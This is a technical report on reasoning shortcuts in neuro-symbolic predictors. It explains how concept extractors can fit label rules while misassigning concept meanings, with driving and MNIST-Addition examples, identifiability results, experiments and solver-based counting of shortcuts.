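# Reasoning shortcuts and out-of-distribution generalisation

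## What a reasoning shortcut is

A reasoning shortcut is a fault in neuro-symbolic predictors, which are machine-learning models that reach their answers in two steps. A neural network first identifies named properties of the input, called concepts. A reasoning step then derives the answer, called the label, from those concepts using rules that people wrote beforehand. A model with a reasoning shortcut gives correct labels that obey the rules, but its network has attached the concept names to the wrong properties.

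The usual example, from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), is a car that decides whether to stop or go based on three yes-or-no concepts taken from a camera image: red light, green light and pedestrian. The rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network switches on "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and leaves "pedestrian" off. The car still stops every time it should, because pedestrians and red lights call for the same action. Even a training set covering every possible traffic scene would therefore produce no error to correct.

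This becomes a problem when somebody reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that lets the driver ignore red lights in an emergency. The network still predicts a red light when a person steps into the road, so the new rule allows the ambulance to drive on.

| On the road | Network's output | Action, ordinary rule | Action, emergency | Correct action, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
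| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | red light | stop | go | stop |

The same network gets all four actions right under the ordinary rule but two of them wrong in an emergency, both in scenes with a person.

A reasoning shortcut does some damage even before the model is used in an ambulance. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) point out in their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that an explanation based on the model's concepts would give a red light as the reason for stopping when there was only a pedestrian. Formal verification suffers too. An engineer might want to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, but the proof would rely on the network's own "pedestrian" concept, which in this case never activates. They grant that a shortcut is harmless if people only need accurate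 labels that follow the rules. That seems fair as long as the inputs and rules stay as they were in training, which few people who deploy a model can guarantee.

### The parts of a neuro-symbolic predictor

Most of the research uses a smaller task than driving, called MNIST-Addition, which *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, and the concept extractor is a neural network that turns each image into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9. The prior knowledge is a single rule that the label equals the sum of the two digits. The inference layer applies that rule to the extractor's output and produces the label, a number from 0 to 18.

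Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits. For a 3 and a 5, the label is 8. The individual digits are not labelled, so the network has to infer them from the error in the sum. When the label is 5, six ordered pairs of digits give the correct sum, from (0, 5) to (5, 0). Training raises the total probability of these six pairs, regardless of how the network divides it among them. Only other examples, in which the same digits are paired with different ones, can narrow the choice.

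With few training examples, many readings of the digits can fit the data. The overview gives a toy training set with two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The intended reading of the digits fits both, but so does a network that reads a 2 as a 4, a 3 as a 1, a 4 as a 3 and a 5 as a 6, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. This network gets the sum of every other pair of these four digits wrong. For example, it gives 7 for a 4 and a 2, and 12 for two 5s.

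Training does not always produce a shortcut. Manhaeve and colleagues expected the digit network to be reusable in any task involving digits, and their extended paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), provides some evidence for this. They took a network trained on 30,000 single-digit sums and used it, with no further training, in a program that adds two-digit numbers. It got 93.4% of the sums right, compared with 95.2% for a model trained directly on the longer sums. The network must therefore have learned to read the digits more or less as intended. The program used the same network for every image, which helped by ruling out many wrong readings in advance.

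Annotating the concepts as well as the labels can help prevent shortcuts. This would be easy for handwritten digits, but it is a good deal of work for traffic scenes. BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, has 21 yes-or-no concepts behind four possible actions, so a fully annotated frame needs 21 judgements on top of the actions. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) lists this extra work as a practical drawback, and in most cases developers train on labels alone.

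There was also a belief that annotation was unnecessary. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes a loose consensus that the rules would themselves ensure good concepts, and that any remaining problems were "learning artifacts". The belief is understandable, because in an ordinary logic program the programmer decides what a symbol such as "red light" means. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the programmer supplies only the symbol's name and the rules around it, and training determines its meaning.

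### Three ways of using the rules

Three architectures recur in the experiments and differ in where they use the rules. To compare them, suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2 for some image, and treats the two as independent.

DeepProbLog builds the rules into the model as a layer, which works both in training and in use. It computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it:

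p(y | x) = Σ_c 1[(c, y) satisfies K] · p(c | x)

Here x is the input, y the label, c a combination of concepts and K the prior knowledge. The bracket equals 1 if c and y together satisfy K, and 0 otherwise. The formula takes this simple form when each combination of concepts determines a single label, as in both examples so far. For the image above, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

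The Semantic Loss turns the rules into a penalty during training. A neural network predicts both the concepts and the label, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the same sum, computed for the correct label. If the car should have stopped, the penalty is about 0.08. After training, the rules are no longer used and the network predicts the label directly, so its predictions are not guaranteed to follow the rules on new inputs.

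Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They turn the rules into a formula that scores how well the predicted concepts and the correct label satisfy them, and training increases this score. To make a prediction, the model takes the most probable concepts and then chooses the label that best satisfies the rules.

These differences affect speed and guarantees about the output, but they give little protection against shortcuts. Swapping the two probabilities in the example, so that "pedestrian" has 0.9 and "red light" 0.2, leaves DeepProbLog's result at 0.92. Marconato and colleagues proved a more general version of this in 2023. As long as the rules give each combination of concepts one label, and the extractor maps each input to a single combination, a wrong assignment of meanings that is optimal for one of the three architectures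 is also optimal for the other two.

### How it differs from an ordinary shortcut

Machine-learning researchers already used the word "shortcut" in a different sense, for a classifier's reliance on a feature that is unrelated to the task but correlates with the right answer in the training data. An image classifier may rely on a watermark that appears on most of the training pictures of one class, on the background, or on text printed in the corner of an X-ray. When the feature disappears, the classifier fails.

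In the driving example, the network responds to the pedestrian, who is there and is the reason to stop, but it assigns her to the wrong concept. A map of the pixels behind the decision could look correct, so someone who checked the car only for reliance on irrelevant features might well pass it.

The remedies also differ. Adding pictures without the watermark breaks the spurious link between feature and class. More data can remove reasoning shortcuts that exist because certain combinations of concepts were missing from training, but others, such as the confusion of pedestrians with red lights, persist even when no combination is missing. Still, accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model has either fault, and selective sampling can produce both. A neuro-symbolic model can also have an ordinary shortcut while its concepts are sound, a case that Marconato and colleagues distinguish from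 reasoning shortcuts.

### Four kinds of new input

Data are "in-distribution" if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and "out-of-distribution" otherwise. This distinction is too coarse for judging a neuro-symbolic predictor, because a model can perform well under one kind of distribution change and fail under another.

The change that looks mildest is an unseen combination of known concepts, where every concept value occurred in training but these values never occurred together. The combinations that did occur make up the support of the training distribution. In the toy example with two sums, a 4 next to a 2 lies outside the support, and the network gives their sum as 7 instead of 6, even though both digits occurred in training.

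In the ambulance example, the model fails because the rules change while the concepts stay the same. The images need not change either. If we replace addition with multiplication in the toy example, the model fails on one of its own training pairs. It takes the 4 and the 5 for a 3 and a 6, so it now answers 18 instead of 20. Only the relation between input and label is new, so a test that checks only for unusual images would not detect the change.

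In continual learning, a model is trained on a sequence of tasks, and the aim is to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The extractor can therefore change between tasks. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, let both the data and the rules vary between tasks while the meanings of the concepts stay fixed. For example, whether a picture shows a dog does not depend on the role dogs play in the current rules. A shortcut learned on an early task can then harm learning on later ones. In an example from the overview, developers fine-tune the faulty driving model on a task that adds stop signs, and the network may learn to equate stop signs with its already corrupted concept of "red light".

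A change in appearance alters how things look, such as a different person's handwriting or rain on the windscreen, but leaves the concepts, their combinations and the rules the same. Marconato and colleagues' model of how data arise treats such features as "style", which shapes the image but does not affect the label. Performance under changed appearance is only weak evidence for or against a reasoning shortcut. An extractor that has learned all the right meanings can still fail on unfamiliar handwriting, while a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights may keep confusing them in the rain and still stop the car when it should.

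In practice the changes occur together. Testing the model with an ambulance service in another city would involve new rules, new streets and new combinations of things on them, and nobody could tell from a single accuracy figure which of these the model had failed on.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers observed reasoning shortcuts before the term existed. The 2026 overview traces reports in neuro-symbolic work back to 2018, with others in 2020 and 2021. The extended DeepProbLog paper describes several cases. In one, a network had to classify three images of digits, given only that the third digit was the sum of the first two. Trained on this rule alone, it soon classified every digit as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. Adding a term to the training loss that penalised this kind of collapse led to the right digits, but only when the term had enough weight.

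*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* also reports an experiment in which two networks classified two coins as heads or tails, with only "same" or "different" as the label. Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found another that was logically equivalent, such as one with heads and tails swapped. The team had expected this because four solutions fit the labels, so about a quarter of the successful runs should find the intended one, as 11 of the 44 did. Adding ten examples that gave the side of one coin raised the number of runs that found the intended solution to 92 out of 100. In a card-game experiment, some runs classified queens as aces and aces as queens. The paper lists those runs as failures to converge, so they may not have predicted the labels accurately, which a reasoning shortcut requires.

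Marconato and colleagues introduced the name in 2023, in their work on continual learning. Marconato, Teso and Passerini credit Li and colleagues with reporting the effect in the same year. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* then gave a formal definition, under which a shortcut fits the training labels as well as any model can, but its concepts differ from the true ones. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traced shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The driving rule has such a symmetry, because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged.

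## Why label accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

The driving rule gives the same action for a pedestrian and a red light, so the action alone cannot show which one the network has detected. The same problem arises whenever rules assign one label to several combinations of concepts, as most useful rules do. MNIST-Addition, for example, has 100 ordered pairs of digits but only 19 possible sums.

### What training on labels optimises

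Training adjusts the concept extractor to raise the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to all the training labels together. In DeepProbLog, a label's probability reaches its maximum of 1 when the extractor puts all its probability on combinations of concepts that lead to that label. The label's probability stays at 1 however the extractor divides its probability among those combinations, such as the six pairs of digits that add up to 5.

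In their 2023 paper on continual learning, Marconato and colleagues stated as a theorem that the likelihood is at its maximum if and only if, for every training example, the predicted concepts satisfy the rules together with that example's label. The true concepts meet this condition, so the intended extractor maximises the likelihood, but so does any other extractor whose concepts meet it.

Their example is MNIST-Addition with only four sums in the training set: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Each of these sums combines a 0, 2 or 4 with a 6 or 8. A network can therefore read every 0, 2 and 4 as one too high and every 6 and 8 as one too low, and all four sums will still be correct. Larger shifts also work, up to a limit of five, where the network reads a 4 as a 9, the highest digit.

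| True digit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Shift of one | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Shift of five | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Six readings fit these sums, and five of them are wrong. (An appendix by Marconato and colleagues gives seven, but the four equations allow only six.) The continual-learning paper reports that DeepProbLog learns a shortcut from these sums in practice.

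New pairs of digits do not always expose the error. The network with a shift of one gives 8 instead of 6 for a 2 and a 4, but it answers correctly for a 0 and an 8 because the two errors cancel out. Both pairs were missing from training.

### More data of the same kind does not settle the matter

Statisticians call something identifiable if an unlimited amount of data would determine it. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues show that the concept extractor is not identifiable from labels when different concept predictions lead to the same label, even if the rules are correct.

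Suppose two combinations of concepts share a label, and we change the true extractor so that wherever it would output one of them, it outputs the other. Every predicted label stays the same, so the likelihood stays at its maximum, but the extractor now gets some concepts wrong. The only requirement is a network flexible enough to represent this change.

The overview also describes two results from learning theory. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that if some labels are compatible with more than one combination of concepts, there is an extractor with zero loss on the labels and infinite loss on the concepts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the truth, so it is infinite when the model gives the true concepts zero probability. In 2025, He and Li proved that a task is learnable if and only if its constraints have exactly one solution.

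### Concept remappings

These arguments are easier to apply if we ignore the images and look only at how true concepts map to predicted ones. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, and let β(g) be the label that the rules derive from it. The concept remapping α maps g to the combination that the network predicts. In the driving example, α maps both "pedestrian" and "pedestrian and red light" to "red light". A perfect extractor predicts every combination correctly, so its α is the identity.

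A remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity, if the network is able to produce it, and if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.

Applying the rules to the predicted concepts gives the same label as applying them to the true concepts, for every combination of concepts that occurs in the training distribution.

A network may make different predictions for two images with the same true concepts, so α(g) averages its predictions over all such images and gives probabilities over combinations instead of a single combination. A remapping is deterministic if it sends each true combination to one predicted combination with certainty. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that, if the concepts can be recovered from the input, each deterministic remapping corresponds to exactly one extractor on the inputs that can occur. A small table of concepts can then stand in for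 a large neural network.

The equation does not constrain combinations outside the support. A network could therefore predict the correct concepts for every combination in the support and make mistakes only on new ones, which is still a reasoning shortcut under the overview's definition. Checking the predicted concepts against annotations would not reveal these mistakes if all the annotated examples came from the training distribution. If the support includes every possible combination, this kind of failure cannot occur, and any shortcut must predict the wrong concepts for at least one combination in the support.

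### Why a larger test set does not help

Suppose two engineers test their driving models on new footage from the same roads. One model has the intended concepts and the other confuses pedestrians with red lights. The images are new, but their combinations of concepts are in the support, so the equation guarantees that both models give the correct action. Their accuracies are therefore equal, however many frames the engineers test.

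No other statistic based on the predicted labels can distinguish the model with the right concepts from the one with the shortcut. Their F1 scores are the same, and so is their calibration, which measures how well the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Model selection has the same problem, because developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate by comparing label performance on a validation set, which gives them no reason to prefer the model with the right concepts.

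A test set can still catch some wrong readings, because a training set is only a sample from the distribution and may miss some combinations in its support. If a small training set contains only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a larger test set will probably contain other pairs and expose a network that misreads these digits. It cannot expose a shortcut that gives the right label for every combination in the support.

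### A worked example with two bits

The smallest useful example in the overview has two concepts, each with a value of 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they are the same. The training set contains all four combinations of values.

There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a predicted combination to each of the four true ones. To get the labels right, a network must map 00 and 11 each to either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each to either 01 or 10. That leaves two options for each of the four combinations, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit all the data. One is the identity and the other 15 are shortcuts.

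Far fewer shortcuts are possible if the same function reads each bit. That function can keep the bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. The two constant functions fail because they make every label 0. Flipping is the only shortcut left. It works because two bits that differ still differ after both are flipped.

The overview doesn't cover reusing the flipped bits for AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, but the result follows from simple arithmetic.

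| True bits | Network's reading | XOR of the reading | Correct XOR | AND of the reading | Correct AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A network with perfect accuracy on XOR gets two of the four inputs wrong on AND.

We can do the same for all 15 shortcuts. Errors on AND depend only on how the network reads 00 and 11. Four of the shortcuts swap these and make two errors. Eight read both as the same combination and make one error. The remaining three make no errors because they only confuse 01 with 10. A rule whose label is the first bit would expose those three. Success under one new rule is therefore some evidence that the concepts are right, but the strength of that evidence depends on which confusions the rule would reveal.

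### An experiment with complete data

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether models learn shortcuts when the training data includes every combination. They used DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on two tasks.

In the first task, the label was the XOR of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network received the bits themselves instead of images, so perception was easy. Four combinations of bits give each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings fit the complete data, and all but one are shortcuts.

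The other task was MNIST-Addition with all 100 pairs of digits and 42,000 training examples. The extractor processed both images together and output both digits, so it could, for example, do the addition itself and output 0 and 8 for a 3 and a 5. The inference layer would then add these and get the right answer. For sums above 9, it could output 9 and the rest of the sum. The number of remappings that fit this task has 79 digits.

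For each method, the team trained models from different random starting points until they had 30 with a likelihood of at least 0.95, then measured how many of those had learned a shortcut. They repeated this with disentangled extractors, in which each predicted concept depends only on the corresponding true concept.

| Method | Three-bit XOR | MNIST-Addition | Both tasks, disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|
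| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The 82.9% figure does not correspond to a whole number of runs out of 30, and the paper does not explain why. Even so, complete data clearly did not prevent shortcuts. The percentages cover only models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, so they show how often an accurate model had learned a shortcut, but not how often training fails in other ways. The high rates on MNIST-Addition also reflect an unusual model design, since most models for this task read each digit separately.

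The disentangled extractors succeeded because they used one function for every bit or digit. Flipping every bit preserves the label in two-bit XOR, but in three-bit XOR it changes whether the number of ones is even or odd, so the label is wrong. If each bit had its own function, the extractor would still count as disentangled, but a network could flip any two of the three bits without changing the label, which leaves three shortcuts. In MNIST-Addition, pairs of equal digits rule out shortcuts when the function is shared. Two 3s must add up to 6, so a function that reads both images in the same way must read each as a 3.

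Label accuracy is informative in this case, and in 2023 Wang and colleagues used label error to bound concept error. According to the overview, their result applies when the same function processes every part of the input and the rules give a different label for each concept repeated throughout the input, such as 0 for two 0s and 2 for two 1s. As the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error, where k is the number of concepts per input. For two digits, cutting the label error from 4% to 1% would halve the bound on the concept error.

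This only works if the data contains repeated concepts. None of the four sums of even digits contains a repeated digit, and each of their five wrong readings uses a single function. XOR fails for a different reason, which is that 00 and 11 have the same label.

### Whether training favours the right concepts

Many solutions can fit the labels, and some may be easier to learn than others. If the intended concepts were easier to learn, training might find them anyway. But according to the overview, there is no reason for training to favour one set of concepts over another when both give the same labels.

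The results on MNIST-Addition suggest that training slightly favours the intended remapping. A random choice among all the remappings that fit would almost never find it, but one of the 30 DeepProbLog models avoided a shortcut, and the Semantic Loss did better. A possible reason is that the network's convolutional layers apply the same filters to both images, which may encourage it to classify a digit the same way in both. The effect was far too weak to rely on, and it did not appear on three-bit XOR. In the earlier coin experiment, too, the successful runs found the intended solution only as often as chance would predict.

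Training can also make a model confident in concepts it has no evidence for. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) cites a proof of this by van Krieken and colleagues, who studied the loss for a single input and its label. They found that the loss usually has several separate minima and favours overconfident predictions.

Two-bit XOR shows how this happens. Suppose the label is 1, so the bits are either 01 or 10. A model with no further information should give each combination a probability of 0.5. But most extractors predict each concept independently. If the network gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1, all four combinations get a probability of 0.25, and the correct label gets only 0.5. To raise the label's probability to 1, the network has to give either 01 or 10 a probability of 1.

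The combinations that a model can exchange in this way without changing the label form a confusion set. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) points out that, under the independence assumption, the model settles on one member of the set without any evidence for preferring it. A driving model that assigns 99% probability to a red light may therefore have no better grounds for doing so than a model that assigns 99% probability to a pedestrian.

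### What the theory assumes

The argument that labels cannot identify the extractor depends on only a few assumptions, mainly that the input affects the label only through the concepts, that the rules are correct and that the network is flexible enough. The first assumption can fail if the list of concepts is too short. Suppose drivers in the training footage also stop for fallen trees, but the model has no concept for them. It can predict those stops only by activating "pedestrian" or "red light", so training on labels encourages it to misuse a concept.

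Counting remappings and comparing them with the identity also requires that the true concepts be recoverable from the input. They are not if, for example, a parked van hides a pedestrian. Even a perfect extractor would then give only a probability for the pedestrian, so its remapping would not be the identity, and we could no longer treat every departure from the identity as a fault. The overview treats this assumption as satisfied for both MNIST-Addition and BDD-OIA, which seems optimistic for real driving footage.

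Each combination of concepts must also determine a single label. Without this, a wrong prediction can fit the data better than the right one. For example, drivers might stop at an amber light three times out of four, while the inference layer treats stopping and going as equally likely. A network that correctly recognises amber then gives "stop" a probability of only 0.5. If it instead divides its probability equally between amber and red, "stop" gets the correct 0.75. Marconato and colleagues proved that when this assumption fails, such mixtures may be the only optimal solutions, even though none of the combinations in them would be optimal alone.

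The definitions of a reasoning shortcut describe a model that fits the labels as well as any model can. Real models fall short of this, so the experiment used a likelihood of 0.95 as an approximation. In such models, a wrong concept may be an ordinary error that more data or better training would correct. A model with 85% label accuracy could have such errors, a shortcut, or both.

### Mixtures of shortcuts

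The counts above include only deterministic remappings, but a network can also spread its probability over several readings. For DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, any mixture of two optimal remappings is also optimal, so if there are two, there are infinitely many, although an extractor that predicts concepts independently cannot express them all. Logic Tensor Networks can penalise such mixtures. With their usual version of "or", an equal mixture of "pedestrian only" and "red light only" satisfies the rule "pedestrian or red light" to a degree of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, below the maximum of 1. This rules out some mixtures but no deterministic shortcuts.

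A mixture can arise in more than one way. One network might give "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability in every scene with a person. Another might give "pedestrian" probability 1 by day and "red light" probability 1 at night. Because the remapping averages over images, both networks have the same remapping if half of these scenes are at night, but only the first network's predictions are uncertain.

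Bortolotti and colleagues showed in 2025 that removing the deterministic shortcuts also eliminates the many mixtures if the inference layer meets a condition called extremality. This condition applies when probability is divided between two combinations that lead to different labels. It requires the most probable label to have a lower probability than at least one of the combinations would give its own label. In MNIST-Addition, the pair (0, 1) gives a sum of 1 with certainty, and (0, 2) gives a sum of 2 with certainty. Any mixture of them gives each sum a probability below 1, so a model cannot reach the maximum likelihood by dividing probability between them.

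If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, and extremality and the other assumptions hold, then every model that maximises the likelihood has learned the true concepts. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss satisfy extremality, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

An inference layer that used only the most probable combination would not satisfy this condition. If an extractor gave probability 0.6 to the correct combination and 0.4 to one with a different label, the layer would still predict the correct label with certainty, so training on labels would never correct the 0.4.

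## Checking a task for shortcuts before training

A developer can check whether a task permits shortcuts before training, using only the rules and a list of the concept combinations that occur in the training data. The developer goes through the possible concept remappings and keeps those that give the right label for every combination on the list.

### The counting formula

Marconato and colleagues turned this check into a formula. Let A be the set of all deterministic remappings that the network is able to produce. The number of them that fit the training labels is

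N = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support]

The condition in the bracket comes from the definition of a shortcut. The intended remapping always satisfies it, so N is at least 1 and there are N − 1 deterministic shortcuts. The formula depends on the earlier assumptions about recoverable concepts and unique labels.

A developer can use the formula to work out how a change would affect N before training. Training on a second task with the same concepts, such as the product of two digits as well as their sum, adds a condition to the bracket, so N cannot rise. Dropping combinations from the support removes conditions, so N cannot fall. Changing the architecture changes A, the set of candidates.

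### Counting with a solver

Listing every candidate remapping is rarely practical. A network that reads two digits jointly has 100 possible predictions for each of 100 pairs, which makes 100¹⁰⁰ remappings. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) therefore evaluates the formula by model counting. A "model" here is an assignment of true or false to each variable in a logical formula that makes the formula true. Model counters are programs that count these assignments without visiting each one.

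The countrss tool is part of rsbench, a collection of test tasks. It represents a remapping as a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the network maps a true value to a particular predicted value. Each cell becomes a true-or-false variable. The tool then builds a logical formula that requires the predicted concepts to give the correct label for every training example, and each solution is one remapping that fits. A solver counts the solutions exactly, or approximately when the task is large. The tool works for every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, the only one with real driving scenes.

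Bortolotti and colleagues tried countrss on two rules for three bits, AND and XOR. With all eight combinations in the training set, it found 6 remappings for AND and 24 for XOR. With one training example, it found 192 for XOR, while for AND it found 48 if the example's label was 1 and 336 if it was 0. They call all of these remappings shortcuts, but they also treat any count above 1 as a sign of a problem, so the counts presumably include the intended remapping.

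The five figures match one choice of A, in which each predicted bit depends on a different true bit, in any order, and can copy, flip or ignore it. Other choices give very different counts for the same rules and complete data. The remaining rows of this table come from simple arithmetic, not the tool.

| What the network can do | Remappings that fit AND | Remappings that fit XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Read any combination as any other | 823,543 | 65,536 |
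| Base each predicted bit on a different true bit, in any order | 6 | 24 |
| Base each predicted bit on its own true bit | 1 | 4 |
| Use one function for every bit | 1 | 1 |

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that XOR is the more ambiguous rule. This is true for the kind of network they counted, but a network that processes all three bits jointly has about twelve times as many ways to fit AND as XOR. Seven of the eight combinations have the label 0 under AND, and such a network can exchange them without changing the label. A count is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the network.

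### The four sums by hand

The earlier training set with only 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12 is small enough to check without a solver. One network reads both digits, so there are 10⁵ = 100,000 ways for it to read the five even digits. Suppose it reads a 0 as d. It must then read a 6 as 6 − d to satisfy the first sum, a 4 as 4 + d to satisfy the second, an 8 as 8 − d to satisfy the fourth, and a 2 as 2 + d to satisfy the third. Every reading has to lie between 0 and 9, so d can only be a whole number from 0 to 5. The correct reading has d = 0, and the other five values give the shortcuts already described.

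Suppose the training set also contains every pair of odd digits. Sums such as 3 + 3 = 6 force the network to read the odd digits correctly. The published papers do not work out how the five shortcuts would then affect new pairs, so the following figures are this report's own calculations. Counting 0 + 6 and 6 + 0 as separate pairs, training covers 25 odd pairs and 8 even ones, leaving 67 of the 100 possible pairs unseen.

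| Unseen pair | Number of pairs | Error in the sum | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| One even digit and one odd digit | 50 | d or −d | 0 |
| Two digits from 0, 2 and 4 | 9 | 2d | 0 |
| Two digits from 6 and 8 | 4 | −2d | 0 |
| 0 with 8, or 2 with 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A network with any of these shortcuts gets every training pair right but only 4 of the 67 unseen pairs, or about 6%.

The same arithmetic shows which new data would help. Adding 0 + 8 = 8 to the training set changes nothing, because the two errors cancel. Adding 0 + 1 = 1 removes all five shortcuts, because the network already reads 1 correctly and must now read 0 as 0. A developer who ran the count first would know to collect that pair instead of thousands more images of the old pairs.

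### Possible shortcuts and learned shortcuts

A count above 1 shows that shortcuts are possible, but training won't necessarily produce one. A higher count also doesn't make a shortcut more likely. In the experiment with complete data, far more remappings fitted MNIST-Addition than three-bit XOR, yet only MNIST-Addition produced any models without shortcuts. The count weights all remappings equally, but training may reach some more easily than others.

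A count of 1 is more informative, because together with extremality it guarantees the right concepts in any model that fits the labels perfectly.

Two counts are useful, one with the combinations that occur in training and one with every possible combination. If only the first count is above 1, more varied data can solve the problem, as with the four sums. If both counts are above 1, the developer has to change something else, such as the rules or the architecture, or annotate some concepts. rsbench marks a task as having ambiguous knowledge if the task's default rules allow shortcuts even with complete data.

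### Shortcuts as symmetries

Counting shows only how many shortcuts there are. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* explains why they exist by describing them as symmetries, which are ways of rearranging the concept values without breaking any rule. It treats the task as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver assigns values to variables so that they meet a list of conditions. The variables are the network's readings of each kind of image, and the conditions come from the rules and the training labels.

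In the paper's opening example, a network has to read the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, knowing only that 0 and 3 add up to 3 and that 1 and 2 do too. If it must read each digit differently, eight readings fit. The two conditions have no digit in common, so the network can swap 1 and 2 without affecting the other pair. Telling it how to read a 1 also settles the 2 but leaves 0 and 3 interchangeable, so two readings remain. (The paper's introduction gives four, but its appendix correctly gives two.)

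The confusion of pedestrians with red lights suggests testing a task by swapping each pair of concept values and checking whether the rules still hold. The paper calls a set of constraints discriminative if no such swap turns one valid reading into another. It proves that every task without shortcuts passes this test, as long as there are as many kinds of image as concept values and the intended reading matches them one to one.

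A task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. Suppose a network reads images of 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each reading after the first to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2). Swapping any two values reverses the order and breaks a rule, so the constraints are discriminative. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the rules, because they shift all three values by the same amount. Checking only swaps between two concepts would miss both shortcuts.

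The rules in this example also connect all three readings, so the shortcuts do not come from separate groups of digits as they did with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The paper leaves open which simple properties of the rules would guarantee a unique reading, so for now a developer has to search for alternative readings.

### How hard the search is

The search can take a lot of computation. Deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete: a proposed shortcut can be verified quickly, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves this by turning any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond exactly to the formula's solutions, so proving that the task has no shortcuts also proves that the formula has no solution, and vice versa. The construction also shows that counting shortcuts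 is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

Repairing a task with as few extra constraints as possible is also hard. Suppose a developer has a list of possible constraints, each of which determines how the network interprets certain kinds of image. Finding the fewest that remove all shortcuts is NP-hard because the problem includes set cover, the classic problem of covering a list of items with the fewest available sets.

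These results describe the worst case, and small tasks take a fraction of a second to check. The paper's verification algorithm first checks that the intended reading satisfies the rules, then excludes it and searches for any other reading that does. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose solvers can list every solution. If the search finds a shortcut, a repair algorithm picks a kind of image that the shortcut misreads, adds a constraint that requires the correct reading of that kind of image, and searches again. A developer would usually enforce such a constraint by annotating examples of that kind of image.

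The paper tested both algorithms on eight tasks from rsbench. MNIST-Math uses systems of equations, CLE4EVR uses rendered objects, Kandinsky uses patterns of coloured shapes, and SDD-OIA uses synthetic driving scenes.

| Task | Readings to determine | Shortcuts, any reading | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Constraints added by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
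| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |

The count of 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd matches a calculation by hand. If there are six ways to read the even digits and six ways to read the odd ones, there are 36 combinations, of which one is correct and the other 35 are shortcuts.

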